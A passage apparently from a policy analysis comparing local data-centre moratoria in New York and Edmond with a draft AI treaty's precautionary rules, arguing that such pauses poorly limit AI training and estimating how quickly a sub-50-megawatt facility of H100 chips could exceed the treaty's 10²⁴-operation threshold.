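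The local pauses nevertheless use uncertainty much as the Protocol does. Officials in New York and Edmond are stopping applications while they find out more, without claiming to have proved that data centres will cause unacceptable harm. Unlike a refusal under Article 10(6), their pauses have an end date. Data Center Watch (2026) observes in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that some governments now act before any developer has proposed a project. That timing lowers the risk of an investment claim, since nobody has yet spent money relying on a permit.

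These pauses are poorly suited to controlling AI training. They block new data centres that would only run existing models for customers, while still allowing training in existing ones. New York's threshold is also far too high to cover the training runs that worry the institute. An H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a data centre just under 50 megawatts could hold about 35,000 of them. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than a day.
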